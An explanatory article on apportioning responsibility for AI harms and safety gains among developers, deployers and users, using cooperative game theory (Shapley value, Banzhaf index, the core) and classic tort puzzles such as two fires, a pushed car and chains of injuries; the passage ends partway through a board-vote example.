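# Dividing causal responsibility among many parties for AI harms and AI safety gains

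## How a shared outcome can be divided: the basic schemes

Apportionment is the division of a harm or benefit among the parties that jointly produced it. Courts have long faced this problem in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when two drivers injure the same pedestrian or several factories poison one river. AI cases tend to involve more parties. One company trains a model (the developer), another builds it into a product (the deployer), a person or firm operates or prompts that product (the user), and funders, auditors and safety researchers may have made the result more or less likely. Similarly, if a new safety test leads a company to hold back a dangerous model, the inventors of the test, the donors who paid them and the company can each claim some credit.

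The usual way to identify a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without a given party. With several parties, this test often fails. Two companies may both be so careless that neither could have prevented a disaster alone, so by this test neither caused it. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that the outcome would have occurred even without some party that contributed to it. When three parties are each necessary for an outcome, each counts as the cause of all of it, and their shares add up to 300 percent.

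Most formal methods for dividing a shared outcome come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can bring about together and how their members might share it. Lloyd Shapley published the best known, the Shapley value, in 1953, and Donald Gillies defined the core the same year. The Banzhaf index grew out of attempts to measure voters' power. Legal scholars and computer scientists began using these tools much later. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) treats the wrongdoers in a tort case as players in a cooperative game. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) takes a similar approach to moral blame, motivated partly by self-driving cars.

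### Four questions about one harm

In an invented case, a user misused an AI system and caused a harm of 100. The misuse could succeed through either of two openings in the system. The developer should have closed one and the deployer the other, but both carelessly failed to. The harm therefore required the user's misuse and the carelessness of at least one company, and all three parties were at fault. The question "How responsible is the developer?" has at least four readings, with different answers.

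On a causal reading, the developer's share is the part of the 100 that its conduct accounts for, whatever it knew or intended. Ferey and Dehez separate this causal share from the degree of fault. Their scheme starts with the causal facts, and a judge who thinks one party behaved worse than another can then adjust the result by giving the parties unequal weights.

Blame depends in addition on what a party believed, or ought to have believed, and on what a better choice would have cost. Friedenberg and Halpern start from an earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which for a single party runs:

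blame = (rise in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The rise in probability compares what the party did with an alternative it had, and counts as zero if the alternative was no better. The extra cost of the alternative counts as zero if it was less costly. N, in this formula only, is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes a costly alternative less of an excuse. A party's blame is the highest figure that any available alternative yields. Suppose the developer had reason to think that leaving its opening raised the probability of harm from 10 to 30 percent, and that closing it would have cost a quarter of N. Its blame relative to that alternative is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The calculation can use beliefs other than the party's own. We blame a drunk driver who sincerely thought it was safe to drive, because we do not accept that belief.

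Legal liability is what a court can make a party pay. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole 100 from any one liable party. That party may then seek repayment from the others, in which case someone still has to work out the shares. Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that joint and several liability treats every defendant as fully to blame. They think it more reasonable to conclude that courts impose payments based on more than blame.

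The last reading concerns what a regulator, a company or a donor should do next time. For this purpose, shares that add up to the whole can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a harm of 100 is certain unless one of two parties takes a precaution that costs 60. A party that expects to bear the full harm will take the precaution. If both expect to bear half, each compares 60 with 50 and does nothing, and society is 40 worse off. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge the general result from the economics of tort law that the charges which minimise social cost sometimes add up to more than the damage, and sometimes to less. They choose fairness after the event over incentives before it, and they say that there is a trade-off.

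In the invented case, these answers can differ widely. If the user cannot be found and the developer is bankrupt, the deployer may have to pay all 100 even though its causal share is small. The deployer may also deserve little blame if it had good reason to trust the developer's assurances. And a regulator who makes only the deployer close its opening achieves nothing, because the developer's opening remains.

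### What each group would have caused

All the schemes below, apart from equal division, work from the same raw material. A coalition is any subset of the parties, considered as if only its members had acted as they did. The value function, written v(S), gives the harm or benefit that each coalition S would have produced without the others; Ferey and Dehez call it "potential damage". To say what would have happened "without the others" one needs a baseline, a statement of what the remaining parties would have done instead. Ferey and Dehez use the world in which those parties had not acted wrongfully. On that baseline a user outside the coalition refrains from misuse, and a company outside it closes its opening. The case then looks like this:

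- Any one party alone: 0
- Developer and deployer: 0
- User and developer: 100
- User and deployer: 100
- All three: 100

Only the last line records something that happened. The others are claims about what would have happened with only some of the parties involved, and someone has to support them with logs, engineering tests or expert testimony. Each possible coalition needs its own number, so three parties require seven numbers and ten parties require 1,023.

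Party i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in the outcome when i joins, v(S with i) − v(S). The developer's marginal contribution is 100 when it joins the user alone, but 0 when it joins the user and deployer together, because the deployer's opening already lets the misuse through. The schemes differ mainly in how much weight they give each of these two figures.

### Five schemes and their answers

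Write N for the set of all parties and n for their number. Counterfactual contribution takes a single marginal contribution, the one to everybody else together:

counterfactual contribution of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without the user's misuse there is no harm, so the user's figure is 100. Without the developer's carelessness the harm is still 100, so the developer's figure is 0, and the deployer's is 0 for the same reason. These figures correctly show whether each party could have changed the result by acting differently on its own, but they don't account for what parties could have changed together. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish die if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish. All 100 overfish and the fish die, though no fisherman could have saved them by acting differently alone.

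Equal division gives each party v(N)/n, here 33.3. It needs no counterfactual evidence, which is attractive when there is none. But it assigns the user, whose misuse was indispensable, the same share as a company whose carelessness merely duplicated another's. It would also assign an equal share to a bystander wrongly listed as a party.

The Shapley value is a party's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as lining the players up at random and recording what each one adds to those already there. Three parties can line up in six orders. In the two orders where the user comes first, the first company to arrive adds the 100. In the other four, at least one company is already there when the user arrives, so the user adds the 100.

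| Order of joining | Who adds the 100 |
|---|---|
| User, developer, deployer | Developer |
| User, deployer, developer | Deployer |
| Developer, user, deployer | User |
| Deployer, user, developer | User |
| Developer, deployer, user | User |
| Deployer, developer, user | User |

The user's share is four sixths of 100, or 66.7, and each company's is one sixth, or 16.7. With many parties it is quicker to group the orders by who has already joined, and that gives the standard formula:

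Shapley value of i = sum, over every coalition S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parties in S, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For three parties, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each other party alone, and 1/3 for joining the other two.

Shapley's own paper gives the same numbers for a market in which one trader owns a left glove and two own right gloves. A pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. The owner of the left glove gets 66.7 cents and the other two get 16.7 cents each, though a competitive market would leave those two with nothing. Shapley justified their small payments by bargaining power, since owners of the common glove could strengthen their position by agreeing to keep some of their number out of the market. This justification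 does not apply to blame, because careless companies do not bargain with a user over an accident that has already happened. The case for a Shapley share of a harm therefore has to rest on the principles behind the formula.

The Banzhaf index averages the same marginal contributions, but gives every coalition of the other parties equal weight:

Banzhaf index of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum, over every coalition S without i, of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

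The user can join four coalitions and adds 100 to three of them, for an average of 75. Each company adds 100 to only one of its four, for an average of 25. The three averages add up to 125, which is more than the harm. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) count the possibility of assigning too much blame as a defect in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. This matters less if one only wants to know how often a party's conduct changes the outcome.

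The core is a set of constraints, and it may allow many divisions, one, or none. A division x belongs to the core if

the shares x add up to v(N), and the members of every coalition S together pay at least v(S).

In other words, no group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone. Ferey and Dehez point out that this rule also sets a maximum. Because the total is fixed, if one group pays at least what it would have caused alone, the remaining parties pay at most what they added, so nobody pays more than their counterfactual contribution. In the example, the user and the developer would have caused 100 without the deployer, so together they must pay 100 and the deployer pays nothing. By the same reasoning, the user and the deployer must together pay 100, so the developer pays nothing. The only division that satisfies the rule has the user paying everything.

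| Scheme | User | Developer | Deployer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Banzhaf index | 75 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Core (only division) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

So the Shapley division lies outside the core, because it assigns the companies part of the responsibility for harm the user and one of them would have caused anyway. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) works through this example at three times the scale and shows that the Shapley value always lies in the core if no party's marginal contribution shrinks as the coalition it joins gets larger. Game theorists call such cases convex. Duplicated carelessness is the typical violation of this condition. Here, the developer adds 100 when it joins the user alone, but nothing when it joins the user and the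 deployer.

The schemes also differ in how much the result depends on who counts as one party. If a single firm both developed and deployed the system, there would have been no harm had it been careful in both roles. Its counterfactual contribution is therefore 100, compared with 0 for each of the two separate companies. Its Shapley share is 50, compared with 33.3 for the two companies combined. A firm could therefore reduce its share by splitting in two. Under the Banzhaf index, the total stays the same, because the merged firm's figure is 50 and the two separate figures also add up to 50. The index has this property, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call 2-efficiency, but its shares do not add up to the whole.

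### The principles behind the Shapley value

The Shapley value has become the default in much of this literature because it is the only scheme that satisfies certain short lists of principles. Shapley's own list comes down to four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly the whole outcome. (This has nothing to do with economic efficiency.)
- Symmetry: two parties that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share.
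- Null party: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same parties are involved in two outcomes, dividing them separately and adding up gives the same shares as dividing the total.

Some presentations, among them Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, list only three, because they word efficiency so that it covers null parties too.

The simplest kind of case shows why these principles allow only one division. Suppose a fixed group causes a harm if all its members act, and no harm occurs otherwise. Parties outside the group are null, so their share is zero. Parties inside it are interchangeable, so their shares are equal. Since the shares must add up to the whole harm, each of the k members is responsible for 1/k of it.

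Every other case is a combination of such simple ones. One simple case is a harm of 100 that requires the user and the developer, and another is a harm of 100 that requires the user and the deployer. Added together, they give 100 for the user with either company and 200 for all three. The real case has only 100 for all three, so it equals the sum of these two cases minus a third simple one, a harm of 100 that requires all three parties. Additivity lets us do the same arithmetic with the shares. The user's share is 50 + 50 − 33.3 = 66.7, and each company's share is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7. Narahari proves that this works for any value function. With three parties there are seven simple cases, one for each coalition, and every value function is a combination of them in exactly one way.

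The proof relies mainly on additivity, which is the hardest of the four principles to defend as fair. Narahari explains linearity, a closely related principle, using a coin toss before a match. A player's expected share before the toss should equal the average of the shares after it. This seems reasonable for money but less clearly so for blame, since two reckless acts that happen to combine may seem worse than the same acts taken separately. The principle is still widely used, and *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) lists linearity among the common axioms, along with equal treatment and efficiency.

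In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), the economist H. Peyton Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two principles, including linearity, with strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if a party's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one case as in another with the same parties, its share is at least as large too. The Shapley value is again the only scheme that satisfies all three principles. The theorem is usually cited as Young (1985), after its journal version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*.

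Strong monotonicity implies that if a party's marginal contributions are the same in two cases, its share is the same in both. Young found this consequence sufficient for the whole proof. The null party principle also follows from it. In a case where no group of parties causes any harm, efficiency and symmetry give every party a share of zero. A null party in any other case has the same marginal contributions as it has in this one, so its share is also zero.

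The same method works for the user's case. The user adds 0 when acting alone, 100 when joining either company and 100 when joining both. In an invented second case, the three parties are all alike: one alone causes 0, any two cause 100, and all three cause 200. The user's marginal contributions are again 0, 100 and 100. Symmetry and efficiency give each party a third of the 200, or 66.7. Because the user's marginal contributions are the same in both cases, the user's share in the original case must also be 66.7. The two companies are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 33.3 equally.

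When no two parties are alike, the argument needs more steps. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a proof that makes the parties alike one at a time. In his example, none of the three players achieves anything alone, players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 1, players 2 and 3 are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. To find player 2's share, he constructs a second game, with a total of 4, that keeps player 2's marginal contributions the same but makes players 1 and 2 interchangeable. A third game, with a total of 3, keeps player 3's marginal contributions from the second game and makes all three players interchangeable, so each gets 1. Since player 3's contributions are the same in the second game, player 3 also gets 1 there, and players 1 and 2 get 1.5 each. Player 2's contributions are the same in the original game, so player 2 gets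 1.5 there too, which matches the result of the Shapley formula.

Young's version is appealing for liability because a party that reduces the damage it adds to every coalition never pays more as a result. For credit, *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) observes that strong monotonicity discourages players from underperforming on purpose. Friedenberg and Halpern chose Young's principles over Shapley's for their subject, as did Ferey and Dehez for theirs.

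In the invented comparison, the user's share is 66.7 both when the total harm is 100 and the user's part in it is unique, and when the total harm is 200 and three parties have behaved identically. Anyone who thinks that a party's share should depend on how its conduct compares with that of the others will reject strong monotonicity, and with it Young's derivation of the formula.

Symmetry and efficiency have critics too. Symmetry gives equal shares to parties that cause equal amounts, and Ferey and Dehez quote Young himself as saying this is implausible when the parties differ in some other way that bears on the division. Intent may be one such difference, since a deliberate misuser and a merely careless company would get equal shares if their marginal contributions matched. On efficiency, Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility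 to a stew. The flavour comes from the combination, and no definite part of it can be traced to a single ingredient. If some blame belongs to a group but to none of its members, the members' shares should not add up to the whole.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the uniqueness theorems need agreement only about the value functions one can build by adding and subtracting the "subgames" of the case at hand, in which only some of the parties take part. People therefore don't have to agree about every conceivable case, including thoroughly artificial ones, as the theorems seem to require.

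### What "not acting" means

No theorem about dividing v can determine what v should be. The figures so far use a baseline without fault, in which each party outside the coalition still exists and does its job properly. One could equally assume that those parties are absent. Without the developer there is no model, without the deployer the user has no access to it, and without the user nobody misuses it. The harm now requires all three, so v is 100 for the full group and 0 for every smaller one. Each party's counterfactual contribution rises to 100, and the Shapley shares become equal, at 33.3 each.

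A drawback of the absence baseline is that it holds a company responsible just for being involved. A developer that had closed its opening and done everything else right would be assigned the same share, as long as its model was in the chain. The baseline also requires a guess about substitutes. If the deployer would otherwise have bought a model from an equally careless vendor, the harm would have occurred without this developer, and v for the user and deployer goes back to 100.

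A more demanding baseline is the best a party could have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure a group's part in a failure by how much its members could have improved the outcome with their best available strategies while everyone else acted as before. Suppose the developer could have trained the model to refuse the misuse however it arrived, covering both openings, and the deployer had no comparable option. Then the harm depends on the user and the developer alone.

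| Baseline | Counterfactual | Shapley | Banzhaf | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fault | 100, 0, 0 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 75, 25, 25 | only 100, 0, 0 |
| Absent altogether | 100, 100, 100 | 33.3 each | 25 each | any division of the 100 |
| Best available action | 100, 100, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | any split between user and developer |

The figures are for the user, developer and deployer, in that order. In the Shapley column, the developer's share ranges from 16.7 to 50 depending on the baseline. On the original baseline, it ranges from 0 to 33.3 across the five schemes. In this example, then, the choice of baseline changes the developer's share as much as the choice of scheme does. Two experts who agree on every fact and on the formula can still give a court very different numbers if they choose different baselines.

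A best-action baseline also requires an assumption about how far people could have coordinated. Friedenberg and Halpern reduce a group's blame according to how hard it would have been for the group to bring about a better outcome. If the fishermen share no common language and cannot coordinate, the group's blame is close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it is high. The Shapley value then divides this blame, already adjusted for belief and difficulty, among the fishermen, rather than dividing the loss of fish itself.

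The baseline matters for credit too. Suppose that all three parties behave well and the harm of 100 never happens. We now measure a coalition S by the harm it prevents when everyone outside it misbehaves, which is v(N) − v(N without S); Pintér calls the result the dual game. The user's restraint would have been enough by itself, and so would the care of the two companies together. The Shapley value again gives 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, now as credit, and the Banzhaf index again gives 75, 25 and 25. But every party's counterfactual contribution, including the user's, is zero, because the harm would not have happened if only one of them had misbehaved. The core is also empty, because the user could claim the full 100 and the two companies together could claim another 100, but there is only 100 to divide.

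## Two fires, a pushed car and a chain of injuries: how tort law's puzzles become games

Courts usually decide whether a wrongful act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Legal scholars have proposed several replacements, but Garmisa (2021) reported that the highest court in Massachusetts kept the but-for test as the standard for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

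The best-known case in which the but-for test fails involves two fires. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, take their version from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of American tort law that judges, lawyers and academics write mainly for the courts. Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each goes to bed without putting out the campfire. The fires spread, join up and destroy a hunting lodge, which either fire alone would have destroyed. If only one camper had been careless, that person would have owed the owner for the whole lodge, but because both were, neither fire counts as a cause under the but-for test and the owner gets nothing.

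The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test to deal with such cases. An act is a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. This means that some set of conditions actually present was enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without the act. Rosaria's fire and the dry forest were enough to destroy the lodge, but the dry forest alone would not have been. The same is true of Vincenzo's fire, so both fires are causes.

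*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing failures among autonomous AI agents, proves a link between the two tests for cases where an extra wrongful act can never prevent the harm. In these cases, a party is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to some group that has no superfluous members and whose absence would have prevented the harm. For the lodge, that group is Rosaria and Vincenzo together. NESS therefore amounts to a but-for test for groups. As *AUDITA* notes, it is also a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't measure how much each party contributed.

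The lodge owner may need to know how much each camper owes, and the two campers need to know once one of them has paid. Sebok (2024) points out in *Damages* that the Restatement's section on multiple sufficient causes makes both campers liable but deliberately leaves the damages to another volume. Under the draft of that volume, two wrongdoers who cause the same harm simultaneously are each liable for all or part of it. The American Law Institute's members approved the full volume in May 2026.

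### Shares for the fires, the car, the bridge and the pond

Ferey and Dehez turn each puzzle into a game, again using the baseline without fault. Suppose the lodge was worth 100. Then v is 100 for Rosaria alone, 100 for Vincenzo alone and 100 for the two together. Whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley share of 50.

The core is empty. Rosaria and Vincenzo would each have to pay at least the 100 that each would have caused alone, but there is only 100 to pay in total. The core's upper limit gives the same result and shows the connection with the but-for test. Nobody may pay more than their counterfactual contribution, which is zero for each camper because the lodge would have burned anyway. Whenever the but-for test clears everybody, the core must be empty, because nobody may pay more than zero and yet the payments must add up to the full damage.

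In the next puzzle, Able, Baker and Charlie carelessly lean on Paul's car, parked at a mountain lookout. It takes two people to push the car over the low kerb, but all three push, and it rolls down the mountain. Each can say that the other two were enough, so again no push counts as a cause under the but-for test. No single push was sufficient either. The value function is 0 for one person and 100 for any two or all three. A person adds the 100 only when joining second, which happens in a third of the orders, so each share is 33.3. No division is in the core, because every pair would have to pay at least 100. The three pairs' payments would then add up to at least 300, but each person belongs to two pairs, so the payments always add up to twice the total, or 200.

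These two cases are symmetrical, so the harm can be divided equally without a formula. The overloaded bridge is harder because the parties' loads differ. The bridge can carry any weight below 16 units, and a train weighing 10 crosses it. Party A has left a load of 6 on the bridge, and B and C have left 3 each. The bridge collapses and a passenger dies. A's load was enough to cause the collapse by itself, and so were B's and C's together, so none of the three is a cause under the but-for test, but all three are under NESS. Intuitively, A contributed more. In the Shapley calculation, A adds the whole harm unless B and C have both joined earlier, as they do in two of the six orders. A's share is therefore 66.7, and B and C have 16.7 each.

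In the last puzzle, three firms pollute a salmon pond, and the fish die if it contains more than 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Firm 1 exceeds the limit together with either of the others, but firms 2 and 3 reach only 60. This is the same game as the invented case of the user and two careless companies, with firm 1 in the user's place, so the shares are again 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. Under the but-for test, firm 1 would pay for everything, although its chemical alone would not have killed the fish. Ferey and Dehez think that could hardly be considered fair.

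| Case | But-for causes | Shapley shares | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires | None | 50, 50 | Empty |
| Paul's car | None | 33.3 each | Empty |
| Bridge (A, B, C) | None | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | Empty |
| Pond (firms 1, 2, 3) | Firm 1 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | Only 100, 0, 0 |

The bridge and the pond have the same shares even though A's load was sufficient but unnecessary and firm 1's chemical was necessary but insufficient. The shares match because the two games are duals, meaning that what a group causes on the bridge equals what the corresponding group's absence would have prevented in the pond. For example, A alone causes the whole 100, and firm 1's absence would have prevented the whole 100.

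In each of the six orders in which the firms can join in the pond, the firm that adds the 100 corresponds to the party that adds it when the order is reversed on the bridge. For example, if the firms join in the order 1, 2, 3, firm 2 brings the chemical over the limit. The reverse order on the bridge is C, B, A, and B, who corresponds to firm 2, brings the weight up to 16. Since the Shapley value averages over every order, reversing them all doesn't change it.

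The Shapley value therefore cannot distinguish being enough for a harm from being indispensable to it. In the dual of the two fires, where both wrongdoers were needed, each also has a share of 50. The core does distinguish the two cases, because it contains every division when both wrongdoers were needed and is empty when either was enough.

Ferey and Dehez also describe a stranger version of the car case. A pushes with a force of 5 and B with a force of 20, while C pulls the other way with a force of 15. A net force of 10 in either direction would wreck the car. The net push is 10, so the car goes over the edge. A is the only but-for cause, because without A's push the net force would be only 5. Yet the Shapley shares are 33.3 each. C has to pay a third even though C held the car back, because v counts the damage C's pull would have done alone and ignores that it opposed the fall.

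Natural causes raise a similar difficulty. Suppose Rosaria's fire had joined one started by lightning. According to Sebok, the remedies volume takes no position on this case, and game theory doesn't settle it either. If we treat the lightning as a player, Rosaria's share is 50 and the owner bears the rest. If we treat it as part of the normal course of events, the lodge would have been lost anyway and Rosaria's share is zero.

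The draft does have rules for causes that come one after the other, but Sebok finds them inconsistent. In his example, a basketball player has five years left on a contract paying $1 million a year when a careless cyclist ends his career. A year later, just before the trial, a negligent doctor causes him an injury that would also have ended it. Under the draft the cyclist owes $5 million, but if a natural event had caused the second injury, the cyclist would owe $1 million. In effect, the drafters count nature as part of the baseline and exclude other people's wrongdoing from it. Sebok sees no good reason why the amount the cyclist owes should depend on that distinction.

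### A chain of injuries

When each wrongdoer aggravates what earlier ones did, the game is much better behaved. Ferey and Dehez make these successive injuries the main subject of their other 2016 article, on multiple causation. In an invented example, a driver hits a cyclist and breaks her leg, which is a damage of 40. A hospital then operates badly and adds 36. A rehabilitation clinic, treating the results of the bad operation, makes a further mistake that adds 24. Without the accident she would not have been in hospital, and without the bad operation she would not have gone to the clinic. The value function is therefore:

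- Driver alone: 40
- Driver and clinic: 40
- Driver and hospital: 76
- All three: 100
- Any group without the driver: 0

The three immediate damages, d1 = 40, d2 = 36 and d3 = 24, determine all seven values. They also show how to divide the total. The first 40 required only the driver, the next 36 required the driver and the hospital, and the last 24 required all three. Splitting each part equally among those it required, and adding up, gives the Shapley value:

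x1 = d1 + d2/2 + d3/3 = 40 + 18 + 8 = 66

x2 = d2/2 + d3/3 = 18 + 8 = 26

x3 = d3/3 = 8

Ferey and Dehez call this the triangular formula. It extends to longer chains in the same way, so each of the first four parties bears a quarter of d4. *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law* extends the Shapley approach to injuries that branch into several sequences.

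The derivation above uses additivity, but Ferey and Dehez prove that for chains two other principles are enough, provided the shares add up to the total damage. One is that a party who causes no immediate damage pays the same as the next party in the chain. The other, upstream independence, is that nobody's payment depends on how much damage earlier parties caused.

The proof works backwards from the clinic. Suppose first that the driver and the hospital had caused no immediate damage, so that the total was 24. All three would then pay an equal share of 8. By upstream independence, the clinic also pays 8 in the real case. Next, suppose that only the driver had caused no immediate damage, so that the total was 60. The clinic would still pay 8, and the driver and the hospital would split the remaining 52 equally. So the hospital pays 26 in the real case too, leaving 66 for the driver.

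Upstream independence is a reasonable requirement, and other schemes violate it. One is the nucleolus, the division that makes the most dissatisfied group as little dissatisfied as possible. In this example, the clinic would pay 12 under the nucleolus, but only 10 if the hospital's bad operation had added 6 instead of 36, even though the clinic's own mistake was the same.

### Judgments to which nobody can object

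Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. In a later article they call such judgments unobjectionable. These judgments are the divisions in the core. In the example, the driver must pay at least 40, the clinic can't pay more than the 24 it added, and the hospital and the clinic together can't pay more than 60. So nobody pays for damage that came before their own mistake. Equal division is not in the core, because the clinic would pay 33.3.

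Chains always have a non-empty core. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), which applies the Shapley value to harm that companies cause simultaneously by fixing prices, attributes this to convexity, meaning that the harm a party adds never shrinks as the group it joins grows. The hospital, for example, adds nothing on its own but 36 when it joins the driver. The Shapley division of 66, 26 and 8 is therefore in the core, but so are many others, and a judge may want to choose among them according to how badly each party behaved.

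The weighted Shapley value allows this. The judge gives the parties weights w1, w2 and w3 that add up to 1, and each part of the damage is split in proportion to the weights of the parties it required:

x1 = d1 + d2 × w1/(w1 + w2) + d3 × w1

x2 = d2 × w2/(w1 + w2) + d3 × w2

x3 = d3 × w3

With weights of 0.2 for the driver, 0.3 for the hospital and 0.5 for the clinic, the payments are 59.2, 28.8 and 12. The calculation also works in reverse. If a judge orders these payments without explanation, the clinic's 12 out of 24 implies a weight of 0.5, and the hospital's 28.8 then implies a weight of 0.3. Dehez and Ferey show that, for chains in general, any set of weights produces an unobjectionable judgment, and weights can be calculated from any such judgment.

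An English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), follows this pattern. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the badly maintained forecourt of the bank where she worked. The hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the trust 75 percent responsible for the amputation and the bank 25 percent, because the bank's carelessness had brought her to the hospital. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006. With equal weights for the amputation, the trust would have paid £56,004.

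The Restatement recommends the same two steps. The court first divides the damages by causation into parts that cannot be divided further. For each part, it then assigns percentages of responsibility to the parties that caused it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the car door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The jury works out what injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed closed, and the driver alone is liable for those. The driver and the car manufacturer share liability for the additional injury.

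The order of the steps matters. If the Court of Appeal had applied its 75 percent to all of Mrs Webb's damages, the trust would have owed £124,465, which is more than the damages for the amputation.

Ferey and Dehez argue that the weighted Shapley value is the mathematical form of this method. The match is exact with two parties, but with three the Restatement is more flexible, because the jury can choose new percentages for each part. Suppose a jury splits the hospital's 36 equally between the driver and the hospital, but makes the driver pay all of the last 24. The payments are then 82, 18 and 0. This division is unobjectionable, and its revealed weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, yet the jury never chose 70 and 30 percent for any part. Revealed weights are therefore poor evidence of how a court judged each party's fault.

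For the two fires, the standard weights make the more careless camper pay less. The game adds a harm of 100 for Rosaria alone and 100 for Vincenzo alone, then subtracts 100 for the two together. The weights divide the subtracted 100, so a greater weight means a larger deduction. If the court thinks Rosaria was more at fault and gives her a weight of 0.75, she pays 100 − 75 = 25 and Vincenzo pays 75. To make the more careless camper pay more, the court has to apply the weights to the dual game instead, which makes Rosaria pay 75. That division will still be open to objection, because the core is empty.

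### What a court would need to know

The values for the smaller groups are hypothetical, but courts sometimes estimate such figures. In the 1932 New Hampshire case *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a boy lost his balance on a high bridge beam, grabbed an exposed electric wire as he fell, and died of the shock. The court drastically reduced what the electricity company could owe because the fall would have killed or seriously injured him anyway, although nobody could observe how badly it would have hurt him.

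Chains are the easiest case, since a court often needs only the immediate damage at each stage. Asbestos claims are much harder because several companies expose a worker over many years, and removing one of them does not stop the later ones from adding to the risk. Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models to estimate the expected damage from each combination of exposures.

Even with perfect information, the shares depend on how the exposure is divided among the companies. In an example by Michael Green, a law professor whom Ferey and Dehez quote, 21 companies each expose a worker to 5 units of asbestos, and 100 units cause the disease. None is a but-for cause, and each has a Shapley share of 4.8 percent. In a variation, one company supplies 100 units and another supplies 5. The small supplier makes no difference to any group, so its share is zero, although the worker inhaled the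 same 5 units from it and the same 105 in total. The Restatement's drafters leave courts to decide whether a small exposure can count as a cause by combining with part of a larger one.

Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, avoid most of these counterfactuals. They study losses that spread through a network of contracts, such as a supply chain where one cancelled delivery leads to another. They want payments to depend only on actual losses, which are easier to verify. Under their rule, each firm pays a fixed percentage of the total loss, whatever its own part in it. The percentages they propose are themselves a Shapley value, based on how many of the possible paths through the network include each firm. But the firms have to agree to the rule before anything goes wrong, and Rosaria and Vincenzo had no contract with each other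 or with the owner of the lodge.

Ferey and Dehez also assume that courts can put a monetary value on the harm, and that adding a wrongdoer never lowers that value. Real compensation rules can violate the second assumption. Suppose one party causes an illness for which the law awards 80, another then causes the patient's death, and the law awards only 50 for a death. The second party's immediate damage is −30, and by the triangular formula its share is −15, so it would receive 15 for causing the death. Ferey and Dehez exclude such cases from their model.

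## A committee vote in which no single vote mattered

Suppose the eleven directors of an AI company vote, by simple majority, on whether to release a model that the company's testers consider unsafe. All eleven vote yes, and the released model causes serious harm. Each director can truthfully say that voting no would have changed nothing. If the vote had been 6 to 5, every yes vote would have been decisive. Philosophers call the difficulty of tracing a group's responsibility to its members the problem of many hands, a term from Thompson (1980).

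### How close a vote came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure for such cases:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make a director's vote decisive. At 11 to 0, five other directors would have to switch, making the vote 6 to 5, so each director's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 6 to 5, no other vote has to change, so the degree is 1 for each of the six who voted yes. The five who voted no have a degree of 0 because their votes did not help cause the approval.

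For the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, a director outside the coalition votes no. If we set the harm at 1, the figures for each yes voter are:

| Vote | Counterfactual contribution | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 252/1,024 (0.246) |
| 8 to 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 21/128 (0.164) |
| 6 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 (0.031) |

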